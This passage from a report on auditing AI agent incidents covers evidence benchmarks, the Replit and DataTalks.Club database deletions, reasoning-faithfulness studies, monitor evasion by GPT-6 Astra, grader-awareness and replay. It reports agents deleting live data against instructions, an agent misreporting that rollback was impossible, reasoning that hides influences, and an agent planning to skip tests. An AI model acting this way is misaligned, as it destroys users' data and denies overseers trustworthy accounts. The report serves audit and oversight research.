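The ranking of the synthetic setups doesn't change, because each one loses the same point. But several agents across systems go from more than half complete to less than half complete.

The full point is hardest to justify for the public incidents. Solozobov awards it because the authorization envelope replaces the reasoning, but also rates the envelope as structurally unfillable in all three incidents, so the investigator doesn't have the substitute that earned the point.

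Solozobov uses the stricter rule in another paper from the same month, *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (2026). An incident involving the coding platform Replit gets the same seven ratings in both papers, but scores 57.1% in one and 42.9% in the other.

The stricter paper also rates one hand-written sample trace in each of six common formats, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon. The action could be filled in completely from all six traces, the policy was missing from three, and the reasoning was opaque in all six. Single hand-written examples are weak evidence of which vendor's real logs are better.

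Like record fidelity, the average can also hide a decisive gap under either rule. An email with full evidence of everything except who approved it could score 6/7, or 85.7%, and still be undecidable under P-7. Solozobov recognizes this and reports the individual ratings alongside the average. An auditor should use the individual ratings and mostly ignore the average.

### When having a log is mistaken for having an answer

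*DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) attempts to measure the container fallacy. Its 64 synthetic cases cover eight types of record, including delegation tokens, firewall logs and provenance graphs. Eight cases are complete. In the other 56, Solozobov damaged the evidence in one of seven ways, such as removing the policy or making the sources disagree about who acted. A rule overclaims when it classifies the evidence as sufficient although a necessary property is missing, incomplete or in conflict, and the overclaim rate is the share of cases where this happens.

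| Rule for calling the evidence sufficient | Cases called sufficient | Overclaims | Overclaim rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 64 | 56 | 87.5% |
| A trace exists | 56 | 48 | 75% |
| A record fits its required format | 56 | 48 | 75% |
| A ledger or signed record exists | 40 | 32 | 50% |
| Four standard documents all exist | 8 | 0 | 0% |
| A validator for that type of record passes | 8 | 0 | 0% |
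| Each property passes a separate check | 8 | 0 | 0% |

Of the 56 cases that the first trace-based rule classified as sufficient, 48 (86%) were not, which is hardly better than approving every case. However, the overclaim rate depends heavily on the mix of cases. If half the cases were complete instead of one in eight, and the rule otherwise performed the same, its overclaim rate would fall from 75% to about 43%. The benchmark therefore supports the claim that having a trace is weak evidence of sufficiency, but it can't be used to estimate how often real auditors make this mistake.

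It also supports Solozobov's own approach less than one might expect. Checking each property separately avoided overclaims, but so did a simple checklist of documents. Separate checks should have the advantage of identifying what is missing, but the checker judged only 56.25% of the individual properties correctly, and only 25% when sources disagreed about identity.

### Two database losses

Two incidents show what an investigator can establish from public sources. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing Replit's coding agent when it deleted a live database. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Code deleted the infrastructure of DataTalks.Club, an online course platform run by Alexey Grigorev. The table compares the evidence on each property.

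| Property | Replit | DataTalks.Club |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Reported instructions to change nothing, but not the full prompt | Grigorev's description of his instructions, but not the full prompt |
| Policy | A code freeze, but not the rules the platform enforced | An instruction to delete only duplicates, but no written policy |
| Who acted | Replit's agent, as the company's CEO confirmed | Claude Code, while Grigorev watched |
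| Authorization envelope | The agent could reach the live database, but its full permissions are unknown | The agent could run commands and change files, but its full permissions are unknown |
| Reasoning | Explanations the agent gave afterwards | A reason the agent gave before acting |
| Action | A deletion | The command `terraform destroy` |
| State afterwards | Data deleted, then recovered according to Fortune | Database and visible backups deleted, then restored by Amazon |

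#### Replit

The best evidence that Replit's agent deleted the data is a public statement from the company's CEO, Amjad Masad, who had a strong reason to deny it if it were false. Masad wrote that the agent "in development deleted data from the production database" and that this "should never be possible". His statement also shows that nothing in the platform had stopped the agent from reaching live data.

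The agent's own account is much weaker evidence. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent said it had panicked and violated his instructions. It also told him he couldn't roll back the deletion, but Lemkin then recovered the data. Since the agent was wrong about something as easy to check as the rollback, its explanation of its motives deserves little weight.

Counting press reports doesn't help much either. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* lists five reports, but at least three of them attribute the story to Lemkin. The entry's summary sensibly says that the agent "reportedly" deleted the database.

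Solozobov reconstructed the incident from four fragments: a user prompt, an opaque step by the model, a `DROP DATABASE` command and the resulting deletion. The timestamps are placeholders. Neither Fortune nor the AI Incident Database's summary gives the text of the command, so an investigator should find a better source before treating that detail as established.

The sources also disagree about the outcome. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an AI-generated summary, refers to "permanent data loss", which contradicts Fortune's report that Lemkin recovered the data. The "conflicting" category is meant for such disagreements, but Solozobov's software can't assign it and rates the state afterwards as partially fillable.

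#### DataTalks.Club

The evidence on the second incident is much better because Grigorev published a detailed timeline in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. He was using Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and keeps a "state file" listing what it manages. On the evening of February 26, he ran it from a new computer without the state file. Terraform therefore had no record of his existing infrastructure and began creating duplicates of it.

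Grigorev noticed, stopped it, and told Claude Code to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old state file to the new computer. Claude Code replaced the current state file with the old one, then said it would run `terraform destroy` because this would be "cleaner and simpler" than deleting the duplicates with Amazon's command-line tool. Grigorev thought that sounded logical and didn't stop it. But the old state file listed the real course platform, so Terraform destroyed the platform.

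Fortune (2026) gives the root cause as a small setup mistake on a new laptop. This explanation accounts for the duplicates but leaves out the step that made the deletion so destructive. According to Grigorev, the same command would have deleted only the duplicates if Claude Code hadn't replaced the state file. To verify this, an investigator would need both versions of the file and the log entry for the replacement.

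Amazon's support staff provided a second source of evidence by confirming that they had received a request to delete the database along with its backups. They also found a backup that Grigorev couldn't see, and restored the database from it about 24 hours after the deletion. Amazon's record is good evidence that the request was made, but unless Claude Code had its own credentials, the record can't distinguish a request by the agent from one by Grigorev. The public evidence for the agent's role is mainly Grigorev's word, which is fairly credible because he calls the incident his own fault.

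More than a week after the restoration, OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) still said that Grigorev had "lost 2.5 years of data". Grigorev had checked the restored database and found 1,943,200 rows in one table, so his account is the better source on the outcome.

Solozobov rates the two incidents identically, marking both the policy and the authorization envelope as structurally unfillable. That seems too harsh for the DataTalks.Club incident. Grigorev describes the limits he set and some of what the agent could do, so one could rate both properties as partially fillable, which would raise the score from 57.1% to 71.4%.

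Solozobov compares the public incidents with synthetic cases of the same type, which averaged 71.1%, and calls the 14-point difference the "instrumentation premium". For DataTalks.Club, reading one more source and changing two ratings eliminates the premium.

### Who wrote the text when the logs are gone

Sometimes only an agent's output survives, for example because someone copied it into a report. If several agents contributed to the text, an investigator may want to know which one wrote a particular passage.

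Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, propose a method called implicit execution tracing, which is a form of watermarking. Each agent has a secret key that slightly changes the probabilities of the words it generates. The effect on any one word is too small to notice, but it adds up over a passage. An auditor who has all the keys can calculate how well each passage matches each agent:

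f(t, a) = (x_t(a) + … + x_{t+w−1}(a)) / w

Here x_j(a) measures how well the token at position j fits agent a's key, and w is the number of tokens in the passage. The auditor moves this window through the text, looks for points where the best-matching agent changes, and assigns each segment between those points to one agent.

In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. Two existing watermarking methods, adapted to give each agent its own key, assigned 74% to 84% correctly. Language models given only the text assigned 19% to 32% correctly, not much better than chance. The watermark had no clear effect on the agents' accuracy in arithmetic and school mathematics.

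Finding the agent responsible for a failure is much harder. The researchers used transcripts of failed tasks in which people had identified the agent at fault. When the transcripts included the agents' names but no watermark, a language model identified the right agent in 35% to 54% of cases, depending on how it searched the transcript. Without the names, its accuracy fell to between 0% and 4%. Adding the watermark raised it to between 21.5% and 24.5%, so the model still blamed the wrong agent, or none, about three times out of four.

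The method has to be in place before the agents write anything, and it requires every agent to cooperate. Extensive rewriting gradually erases the watermark, and the researchers didn't test whether someone could forge it. The watermark also identifies only who wrote a text. If the document firm lost all its logs, a watermark might show that the mail agent wrote the message to the press, but not who asked for it, whether anyone approved it or which file was attached.

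## Why inputs, outputs and written reasoning may not explain a model's choice

Suppose the document firm kept everything about email tx-23, including the full prompt, the model's reasoning text and the call that sent the document to the press. An auditor could then establish what the model received and produced, but would find it much harder to establish why it chose that address. The lawyer's request, the standing instructions or any of the several documents in the prompt might have led to the choice.

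The auditor can find that the email broke P-7 without knowing what caused the violation. But responsibility often depends on the cause, because a hidden instruction in a document requires a different remedy from an ambiguous request.

### One log, several explanations

The problem follows from four premises:

1. A log entry for a model call fixes one input and one output.
2. Many different computations would give that output for that input.
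3. Some of those computations would give different outputs for other inputs.
4. Explaining why an output occurred means identifying what would have changed it, which depends on the outputs for other inputs.

A log entry therefore fits several explanations and can't show which is right. The fourth premise is the easiest to dispute, since a description of the mechanism that produced an output could also explain it. But a log of inputs and outputs doesn't describe the mechanism either, and a client who asks why the press got the document probably wants to know whether the email would still have gone to the press without the hidden instruction.

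Suppose a lender uses a model to decide on loans, and its log contains two refusals. Both applicants earned less than £30,000 and lived in postcode A. The table shows four rules the model might have followed, with two other applications that the lender hasn't received.

| Application | Refuse low incomes | Refuse postcode A | Refuse if either is true | Refuse only if both are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
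| 1. £22,000, postcode A | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| 2. £25,000, postcode A | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| 3. £60,000, postcode A | Approve | Refuse | Refuse | Approve |
| 4. £22,000, postcode B | Refuse | Approve | Refuse | Approve |

The two logged refusals fit all four rules. The third application distinguishes the income rule from the postcode rule. If the model refuses it, income alone can't be the reason, but the model might still refuse anyone who has a low income or lives in postcode A. The fourth application would show whether it does.

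The rule determines what the first applicant would have needed to change. A better-paid job would have secured the loan under the income rule, but only moving would have helped under the postcode rule. If the model refuses people for either reason, the applicant would have needed to do both, and if it refuses only people with both characteristics, either change would have been enough. Nobody could tell from the two refusals whether the model discriminated illegally, as it might have under a postcode rule.

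This is the same kind of reasoning as Zhao's same-records lemma, applied to what happened inside the model instead of what happened outside it.

### Would more logged cases settle it?

A lender with 10,000 logged decisions can sometimes work out the model's rule. If the log includes plenty of high earners in postcode A and low earners in postcode B, a simple statistical comparison would show which characteristic matters. But the log contains only the applications that people happened to send. If nearly everyone in postcode A has a low income, thousands of cases may be no more informative than the first two. Someone then has to construct the missing case, such as a high earner in postcode A, and run the model on it.

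Many different rules can fit even a varied log. Suppose each application consists of ten yes-or-no facts. There are 2^10, or 1,024, possible applications, and a rule assigns a yes-or-no decision to each one. If the log contains 1,000 different applications, the decisions on the other 24 are unknown, so 2^24 rules (about 16.8 million) fit the log perfectly. Most of these rules are bizarre, and an auditor could reasonably prefer a simple one. But that assumes the model follows a simple rule, and a language model doesn't necessarily compute the simplest rule that fits its past outputs.

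Agents make the problem worse because their prompts are long and rarely repeat. The document agent's log may not contain two cases that differ only in whether a document had a hidden instruction. The provider may also have changed the model during the period the log covers.

A large log is most useful for answering general questions, such as whether the model refuses people from postcode A more often than people with the same income elsewhere. Those answers may be all a regulator needs. The log is less useful for explaining a single email.

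### One sample

A language model normally picks each token at random, according to probabilities it calculates. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that trade securities, notes that such agents don't reliably repeat their decisions when given identical inputs.

The log records only the output the model produced. The entry is the same whether the model had a 0.55 or a 0.99 probability of choosing the press address. Seeing that address once is very weak evidence for 0.99 over 0.55, with a ratio of only 1.8 to 1 (0.99/0.55). Yet the two cases call for different responses. At 0.99, the model would almost always send the document to the press when given the same prompt, while at 0.55 it would send it somewhere else nearly half the time, so a successful test run after the incident would prove very little.

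Token probabilities can help if the firm kept them. The probability of an address is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each of which the model calculates from all the text before it. The address had three tokens with probabilities of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99, so its probability was about 0.85.

This calculation can mislead when the model writes reasoning text first. Suppose the reasoning ends in a plan to email the press in 55% of runs, and the model then chooses the press address with a probability of 0.99. The log of such a run will show 0.99 for the address, because the plan was already in the text. But if the model never chooses the address without the plan, the overall probability is only about 0.54 (0.55 × 0.99). Estimating this overall figure would require running the step many times.

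If nobody kept the token probabilities, the firm may still be able to recalculate them by running the exact recorded text through the same version of the model. If the model runs only on a provider's servers, the firm would need the provider's help.

### Planted hints

Reasoning text could help explain a model's choice, because the model writes out something like a plan before it acts. Its value as evidence depends on its faithfulness, the extent to which the text matches what actually influenced the output.

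Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model's written reasoning acknowledges what influenced its answer. The model first answers a multiple-choice question normally, then gets the same question with a hint that points to a different answer. The six kinds of hint include a user's guess, an answer in the question's metadata and a piece of leaked grading code. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the reasoning text acknowledges it. The test is useful because it compares the model's answers with and without the hint, and an ordinary log doesn't contain that comparison.

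*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Unfaithful reasoning texts tended to be longer than faithful ones, so a long, detailed explanation does not guarantee honesty. When further training made the models use hints more, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

These rates determine how much an auditor can infer when the reasoning text doesn't mention an influence. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a hidden instruction influenced the model, and the model never mentions an instruction that had no effect. If the model acknowledges such influences 25% of the time, finding no mention of the instruction lowers the probability only to 43% (0.375/0.875). If the model acknowledges them 90% of the time, the probability falls to 9% (0.05/0.55).

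#### Measurements from 2026

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models and found 10,276 cases in which a hint changed the answer. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, but the rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Model size had little effect on this rate.

How often the models acknowledged a hint depended heavily on the kind of hint. They acknowledged an answer obtained through unauthorized access 79.4% of the time, a professor's opinion 53.9% of the time, and a claim that the model had chosen the answer earlier 35.5% of the time. An auditor might therefore expect a blatant instruction to appear in the written reasoning more often than a gentle suggestion from the user.

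The absolute figures are less reliable than these comparisons. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, nearly twice Anthropic's figure, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit. The rate also depends on the scoring method. Young's overall rate was 82.6% when scored by keyword matching and a panel of three models, but 69.7% when scored by Claude Sonnet 4.

*Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* describes a rerun of Anthropic's test on thirty models, ten of them versions of Claude. The rerun also failed to reproduce the DeepSeek-R1 results. With Claude 3 Opus as the judge, the faithfulness score was close to Anthropic's, but the newer Claude Opus 4.8 rated the same texts as much more faithful. Nobody can say which judge was right without correct answers to compare their ratings with.

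In the rerun, all thirty models still followed the hints, though the newer Claude models did so less often than the older ones. This corrected some of Anthropic's system cards (the safety reports it publishes with its models), which had suggested that the test no longer worked because recent Claude models hardly used the hints.

All thirty were also more faithful when the hint was wrong than when it was right, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Part of the gap may be an artifact. A model that appears to follow a correct hint might have solved the problem itself on its second attempt, and so have had no influence to report. When the researchers removed questions that a model sometimes answered correctly without a hint, the gap shrank to 19 points.

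OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models were an especially bad case for auditors because they followed incorrect hints more often than most of the models tested, but their reasoning rarely showed this. Their successor, GPT-6 Astra, seems to continue the trend. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning text, and better able to control what that text contains. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI also found Astra less likely to break safety rules overall, so these results don't show that it routinely hides misconduct. But OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the reasoning text.

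#### Can reasoning be faithful without mentioning the hint?

Some researchers think that hint tests make reasoning text look less faithful than it is. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that the text may mention a hint that had no influence, and that it can be faithful without mentioning the hint at all. For instance, a hint might lead the model to consider an option it would have overlooked, and the text might then accurately give the arguments that led the model to choose it.

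This is a fair criticism of hint tests as a general measure of faithfulness, but an auditor still needs to know about the influence that the text left out. If a hidden instruction caused the document agent to consider emailing the press, an accurate account of the arguments that followed would still omit the instruction's role, which is the most important fact.

### When the influence arrives through a tool

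Most hint tests put the hint in the user's message. An agent gets much of its information from tools, and its reasoning text is even less likely to acknowledge influences that arrive this way. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models on questions where the answer might depend on the user's preferences, including one about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The models could learn the user's political views from the user's message or from a tool result. Some versions summarized these views, while others provided raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model had to infer them.

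Gema and colleagues measured how often an answer followed the preference without any statement in the reasoning that the model had decided to tailor it. They call this the unverbalized adoption rate (UAR):

UAR = CFR × (1 − VCR)

CFR is the share of all answers that follow the preference. VCR is the share of those answers for which the decision to tailor the answer appears in the reasoning. UAR is the share of all answers that follow the preference without that decision appearing in the reasoning. If 50 of 100 answers follow the preference and the decision appears in the reasoning for 20 of those 50, CFR is 0.5, VCR is 0.4 and UAR is 0.3.

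In all 15 models, UAR was 3 to 21 percentage points higher when the preference came from a tool, even though the wording was identical. Every model was also less likely to state the decision in its reasoning when it had to infer the preference from raw material. A second judge gave different scores but reproduced the main findings.

Asking the model to explain where its information came from didn't reliably fix the problem. Gema and colleagues added an instruction to attribute every relevant fact to its source and state how it shaped the answer. The gap between tools and user messages narrowed in seven models but widened in four. In four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the models became less open about preferences in the user's message.

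GPT-5.6 Luna also read the transcripts to detect tailored answers. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.71 and 0.73 when it had the prompt, the answer and the reasoning. Including the reasoning improved the score by at most 0.019 when the preference was in the user's message, and had no clear effect when the preference came from a tool. A weaker monitor, GPT-4o-mini, benefited slightly from the reasoning in every condition. For this task, at least, most of the useful evidence was already in the inputs and outputs.

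This is worrying for the document firm, because everything the agent reads in the matter folder comes through a tool. But "email this to the press" is a command rather than a preference, and a model might be more likely to mention such a strange instruction in its reasoning. The researchers also wrote the tool calls instead of letting the models choose them, so the rates could differ in real runs.

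Reasoning text can also be sensible but address the wrong task. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested older models on tasks that required them to stay faithful to a document. When GPT-4o departed from the task, its reasoning typically discussed the document's structure and never mentioned the departure. Claude's reasoning looked responsible but assessed safety instead of doing what the task required. A reader could notice this only by comparing the reasoning with the original instruction, so firms that keep reasoning text should keep the prompt with it.

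### Summaries and hidden reasoning

A firm that keeps only the model's final answer loses most of whatever the reasoning reveals. In a rough keyword count, Young found some acknowledgment of the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning texts but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%.

But with many leading models, a customer can't log the full reasoning text. In the rerun on thirty models, the newest Claude models and all the GPT and Gemini models provided only a summary, produced under the provider's control. The faithfulness scores for these models therefore partly measure the summaries and, according to the rerun, shouldn't be compared directly with scores based on full text.

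If a summary mentions a hidden instruction, the full text probably did too. When the summary doesn't mention one, the auditor can't tell from the log whether the model never wrote about it or the summary left it out. A summary may also make the model's choice look more settled than it was. For example, the model might consider the press address in the full text, reject it twice and then return to it. A summary that contains only the final plan would hide that the model nearly did something else.

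The log should therefore label the text as a summary, so that nobody mistakes it for the original. For an investigation, the provider could decrypt the reasoning that Codex receives encrypted, but whether it would agree is a question of access and disclosure.

Even the full text may omit more in some newer models. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture alarms AI safety experts* (2026), GPT-6 Astra uses "recurrent depth" in part of its design. The model passes its internal numbers through the same layers several times before producing text, so some of its reasoning steps never appear as words. Raschka, in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers*, questions whether this design has anything to do with hidden reasoning. All language models do a lot of computation that never appears in their text, so Astra probably differs from other models in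 degree. Still, auditors have less to read when a developer moves more of the computation out of the text.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research tries to find out what a model computes by examining its internal activity. In principle, this offers evidence about the model's choices that doesn't depend on the model's own description of them.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, reports how researchers traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition of 36 and 59. One part of the computation estimated the sum, while another determined that it must end in 5 because 6 + 9 = 15, and together these gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The answer was correct and the explanation was plausible,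 but it didn't match the traced computation.

An auditor with only the question, the answer and the explanation would have no reason to doubt the school method. (The model gave its account afterwards, whereas reasoning text comes before the answer, so the example is closest to questioning an agent after an incident, as Lemkin did with Replit's.)

A trace is a hypothesis about the computation, and researchers test it by changing the model's internal activity. In another example from the same study, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. When the researchers replaced its internal representation of Texas with that of California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. Such a test is much stronger evidence than a plausible explanation, because it shows what would have changed the output.

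However, the researchers got satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and understanding a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours. The document agent's prompt might contain thousands of words, and its run might include dozens of model calls. In the consensus document from the Singapore meeting, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) also see growing agreement that conventional interpretability methods are limited when applied to agents, which form a goal and then interact with their environment many times.

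A narrower use of interpretability tools is to look for one concept across many runs. A marketing agency's summary of the system card for Claude Fable 5 (Digital Applied, 2026) describes internal signs that the model was aware of being graded. These signs appeared in about 24% of training episodes in coding environments where cheating the grader was a serious risk, while the rate in real use was about 3%. The reasoning text almost never mentioned this awareness, and only the interpretability tools revealed it. The figures are second-hand and need checking against the system card, but they suggest how such tools could help in an audit.

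For the document agent, a similar tool might indicate whether the model had represented the hidden text as an instruction. If it had, the auditor would have good reason to test whether removing the text changed the outcome, since the representation alone wouldn't prove that the instruction caused the email. The auditor would need evidence that the tool worked on this model and this kind of text, and access to the model's internal activity. Ezell and colleagues suggest that when an incident is serious enough, developers give investigators this access, either on the developers' premises or through specially built interfaces.

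### Whether to record the reasoning

Even if reasoning text is often incomplete, Ezell and colleagues think it belongs in an audit log because it can reveal false assumptions or an explicit plan. They cite an evaluation of an OpenAI agent whose reasoning text described a strategy to cheat by skipping the tests of its code. They acknowledge that such text isn't always faithful. Bengio and colleagues want agent developers to record reasoning traces that include rejected plans and how retrieved information influenced decisions. They too warn that these traces may not match the model's underlying reasoning.

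Solozobov, who regards explaining a model as a separate task from governing it, would leave the reasoning out of the reconstruction and rely on the authorization envelope. The method treats reasoning as opaque even for conventional systems that follow explicit rules, so it discards good evidence in cases where an auditor could read the rule.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they are mostly answering different questions. Under P-7, the document agent needed a grant to email the press, and no reasoning text could make up for a missing one, so Solozobov is right to ignore the reasoning when judging whether the email was authorized. But the firm also has to prevent another such email, and even an unreliable clue can save a lot of time. If the reasoning text mentions an instruction in a particular document, an investigator can open the document and look for it.

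Ren and colleagues combine these views sensibly by ranking evidence about trading agents as an auditor would. They put the agent's own reasoning and stated confidence at the bottom, as "management representation", the auditing term for what a company's managers tell the auditor, who doesn't accept it as proof. Internal records, such as order and tool logs, rank higher. Rerunning the decision, inspecting the model and getting confirmation from outside parties rank higher still.

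In a fictional example, a false headline leads an agent to buy shares in Nvidia. The agent reports a total of 3,000 shares, but the broker's statement shows 2,800. The reviewer should use the broker's number and test the agent's stated reason for buying by rerunning the decision with and without the headline.

Apart from cost and sensitivity, the main argument against recording reasoning is that monitoring might change it. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* (2026) quotes a finding in GPT-6 Astra's system card that telling the model about a monitor could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately. Gema and colleagues found smaller and less consistent effects when they told their 15 models that a system would review their reasoning. Both effects came from telling the model about the monitoring, which a firm usually has no reason to do. A harness can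 save the reasoning without mentioning this in the prompt.

Training on the recorded reasoning is riskier. Ezell and colleagues cite research finding that penalizing a model for reasoning about cheating could lead it to hide its intentions and keep misbehaving. A developer that trains away suspicious passages in logged reasoning could therefore end up with cleaner logs but no better behavior.

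## Replaying a run to test the record

Several explanations fit the log of email tx-23, so an auditor who wants to know why the document went to the press needs evidence from outside the log. One way to get it is to rerun the step. "Replay" can mean three operations, and each tests something different.

| Operation | What the investigator does | What it tests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
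| Playback | Feeds the model's recorded replies to the harness without running the model | Whether the harness turns those replies into the logged actions | Whether the model really produced the replies |
| Re-execution | Runs the model again on the recorded inputs | Whether the recorded output is plausible for that model and input | Why the model produced it |
| Altered rerun | Runs the model many times with one input changed, and many times without the change | Whether that input affects how often the action occurs | How the input had its effect |

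### Playing back the recorded replies

If the document firm gets the provider's copy of the model's replies from the run that produced tx-23, an engineer can feed those replies and the recorded tool results to a fresh copy of the harness. The harness should be connected to a dummy mail server so that the press doesn't receive the document twice. It should make the same tool calls and write the same log, apart from times and random identifiers. If the new log has an entry that the original lacks, the firm may have been running a different version of the harness, or someone may have changed the log.

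Playback takes little compute and avoids the model's randomness. It is good at finding errors in the code that turns a model's text into a recorded decision. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) describes test software that searched an agent's reply to a compliance alert for the label "escalate", "dismiss" or "investigate". If it found none, it recorded "investigate". The logs don't distinguish these defaults from labels the model actually chose. Playing the original replies back through the same code would show which were defaults, but only if someone had kept the replies.

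Permission checks are also easy to repeat if ordinary software runs them. Ren and colleagues describe a trading system in which the agent can only propose an order, and a fixed program then checks its identity, mandate and approvals. The program always gives the same answer for the same proposal and records, so an auditor can repeat the check exactly, even if the model would never propose that trade again.

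### What someone has to save

Re-execution and altered reruns need much more than the replies. The firm or the provider must have kept:

- the exact model version, since a short name such as "latest" can refer to a different model a month later
- the full context at that step, including any condensed history and the tool definitions
- the sampling settings that the harness sent, and the random seed if there was one
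- every tool response, including errors and retries
- the state of the environment, such as the files in the matter folder and the date
- the version of the harness, including its rules for reading replies and stopping

The settings in a log can be wrong. Khatchadourian's logs recorded a temperature of zero for the Claude models, but the software had never sent Anthropic a temperature, so the models ran at Anthropic's default. Anyone replaying the runs from the log would have used the wrong setting.

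Tool responses raise a harder problem. In a live rerun, the document agent opens the matter folder again, and if someone has edited the folder since March, the agent may behave differently for that reason alone. A controlled replay gives the agent the recorded responses instead, but the agent might ask for a document it didn't open the first time, for which no response was recorded. Khatchadourian recommends deciding in advance how to handle such calls, and resetting the environment between attempts if the tools can change it. A frozen copy of the whole folder would solve the problem for the document agent, but nobody can freeze the whole web for an agent that browses.

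#### Extra requirements for trading agents

Providers can update the models on their servers without notice, so an order may come from a different model version than the one a trading firm tested. Ren and colleagues point out that when a replayed decision differs from the original, an auditor can't tell whether the cause was random sampling, a new model version or a changed input. They therefore want the record to include the model version and configuration, time-stamped inputs, the agent's reasoning, the link from each order to its intent, and any human intervention. The studies they reviewed recorded at most three of these five items.

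A newer model is a particularly poor substitute in trading because its training data may cover what happened after the trade. If an auditor reruns a March trade on a model trained on news from April, that news may include how the share price moved. Ren and colleagues cite a test in which all six models from 2026 used information about later events when given the date of an old economic snapshot.

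### Why an exact repeat can fail

Even if everything was saved, the model may give a different reply when the run is replayed. The most obvious reason is random sampling. Setting the temperature to zero removes it, because the model then always picks the most probable token, but replies can still differ because of rounding.

Computers store most of the numbers in a model with a limited number of digits, so a total can depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,230, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,230 + 4, it gets 1,234 and rounds it to 1,230, and adding the second 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,230 + 8 is 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240. Real computers keep more digits, but a model performs an enormous number of additions, and a tiny difference can decide which of two almost equally probable tokens ranks higher.

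*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, argues that a common explanation for why the order changes is mostly wrong for language models. According to that explanation, a graphics chip does many calculations at once and they finish in an unpredictable order. But when the same chip multiplied the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times, the result never changed.

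The main cause is batching. A server processes requests from several customers together, and its software groups the additions differently depending on how many requests are in the batch. The document agent's reply can therefore depend on how busy the server was, which the firm cannot know or record.

#### The Feynman experiment

Thinking Machines sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, 1,000 times at temperature zero. The 1,000-token replies came in 80 distinct versions, and the most common version appeared 78 times.

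All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York", and eight gave it as "New York City". Other differences appeared later. Two runs of an agent can diverge in the same way, but a different token might lead the agent to open a different file, after which the runs have less and less in common.

To fix this, Thinking Machines rewrote the operations that add up long lists of numbers so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch. All 1,000 replies were then identical. The new code was slower. In a test with a smaller model, a set of requests that normally took 26 seconds took 55 with the first version and 42 with an improved one. The company hadn't tried very hard to optimize the code, so it could probably be made faster.

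This remedy has to be in place before the disputed run. If the provider used ordinary code for that run and the slower code for the reruns, every rerun would give the same reply, but it might not be the reply in the log. A different chip or software version can also change the results, so the record should include those too.

### Checking which model wrote a reply

An auditor may need to check whether the stated model produced the recorded text, since the firm might have switched to a cheaper model or someone might have written the reply by hand. Running the stated model again and comparing the two replies is a poor test, because its replies to the same prompt can differ even at temperature zero.

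A better test keeps the recorded text fixed and recalculates its token probabilities with a trusted copy of the model, so that one early difference can't affect all the later comparisons. At temperature zero, the recorded token should nearly always be the model's most probable token, and any exception should be almost as probable. All 80 versions of the Feynman reply should pass this test, but a reply from a different model would probably contain many tokens that were clearly less probable than the top one.

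With random sampling, a genuine reply can contain improbable tokens, so this simple test no longer works. If the provider kept the random seed and the sampling method, the investigator can repeat the random draws. Suppose the model picks "Queens" whenever a random number between 0 and 1 falls below the token's probability, which was 0.5501 in the original run but is 0.5499 in the check. A draw between those two values would give a different token, but almost any other draw would give the same one, so rounding should cause only a few mismatches.

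The test is less reliable on short texts. Suppose a genuine reply has mismatches at 2% of its tokens, and a reply from another model has them at 10%. Over 500 tokens, the investigator would expect about 10 mismatches in the genuine reply and 50 in the other, which are easy to tell apart. But an email call might be only 20 tokens long, and the other model would produce one with no mismatches about 12% of the time (0.9^20). The investigator should therefore check many calls from the same run together.

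Passing the test doesn't prove that the reply is authentic. Someone could have run the right model after the incident, picked a convenient reply and put it in the log. A provider's copy or an outside checkpoint from the time of the run would be better evidence that this didn't happen.

### Deciding whether two runs match

An agent can reach the same decision by different routes. Khatchadourian analyzed 2,957 runs of financial agents on invented cases involving either compliance alerts or errors in trading data. The table gives the share of cases in which every run matched, for some of the models tested.

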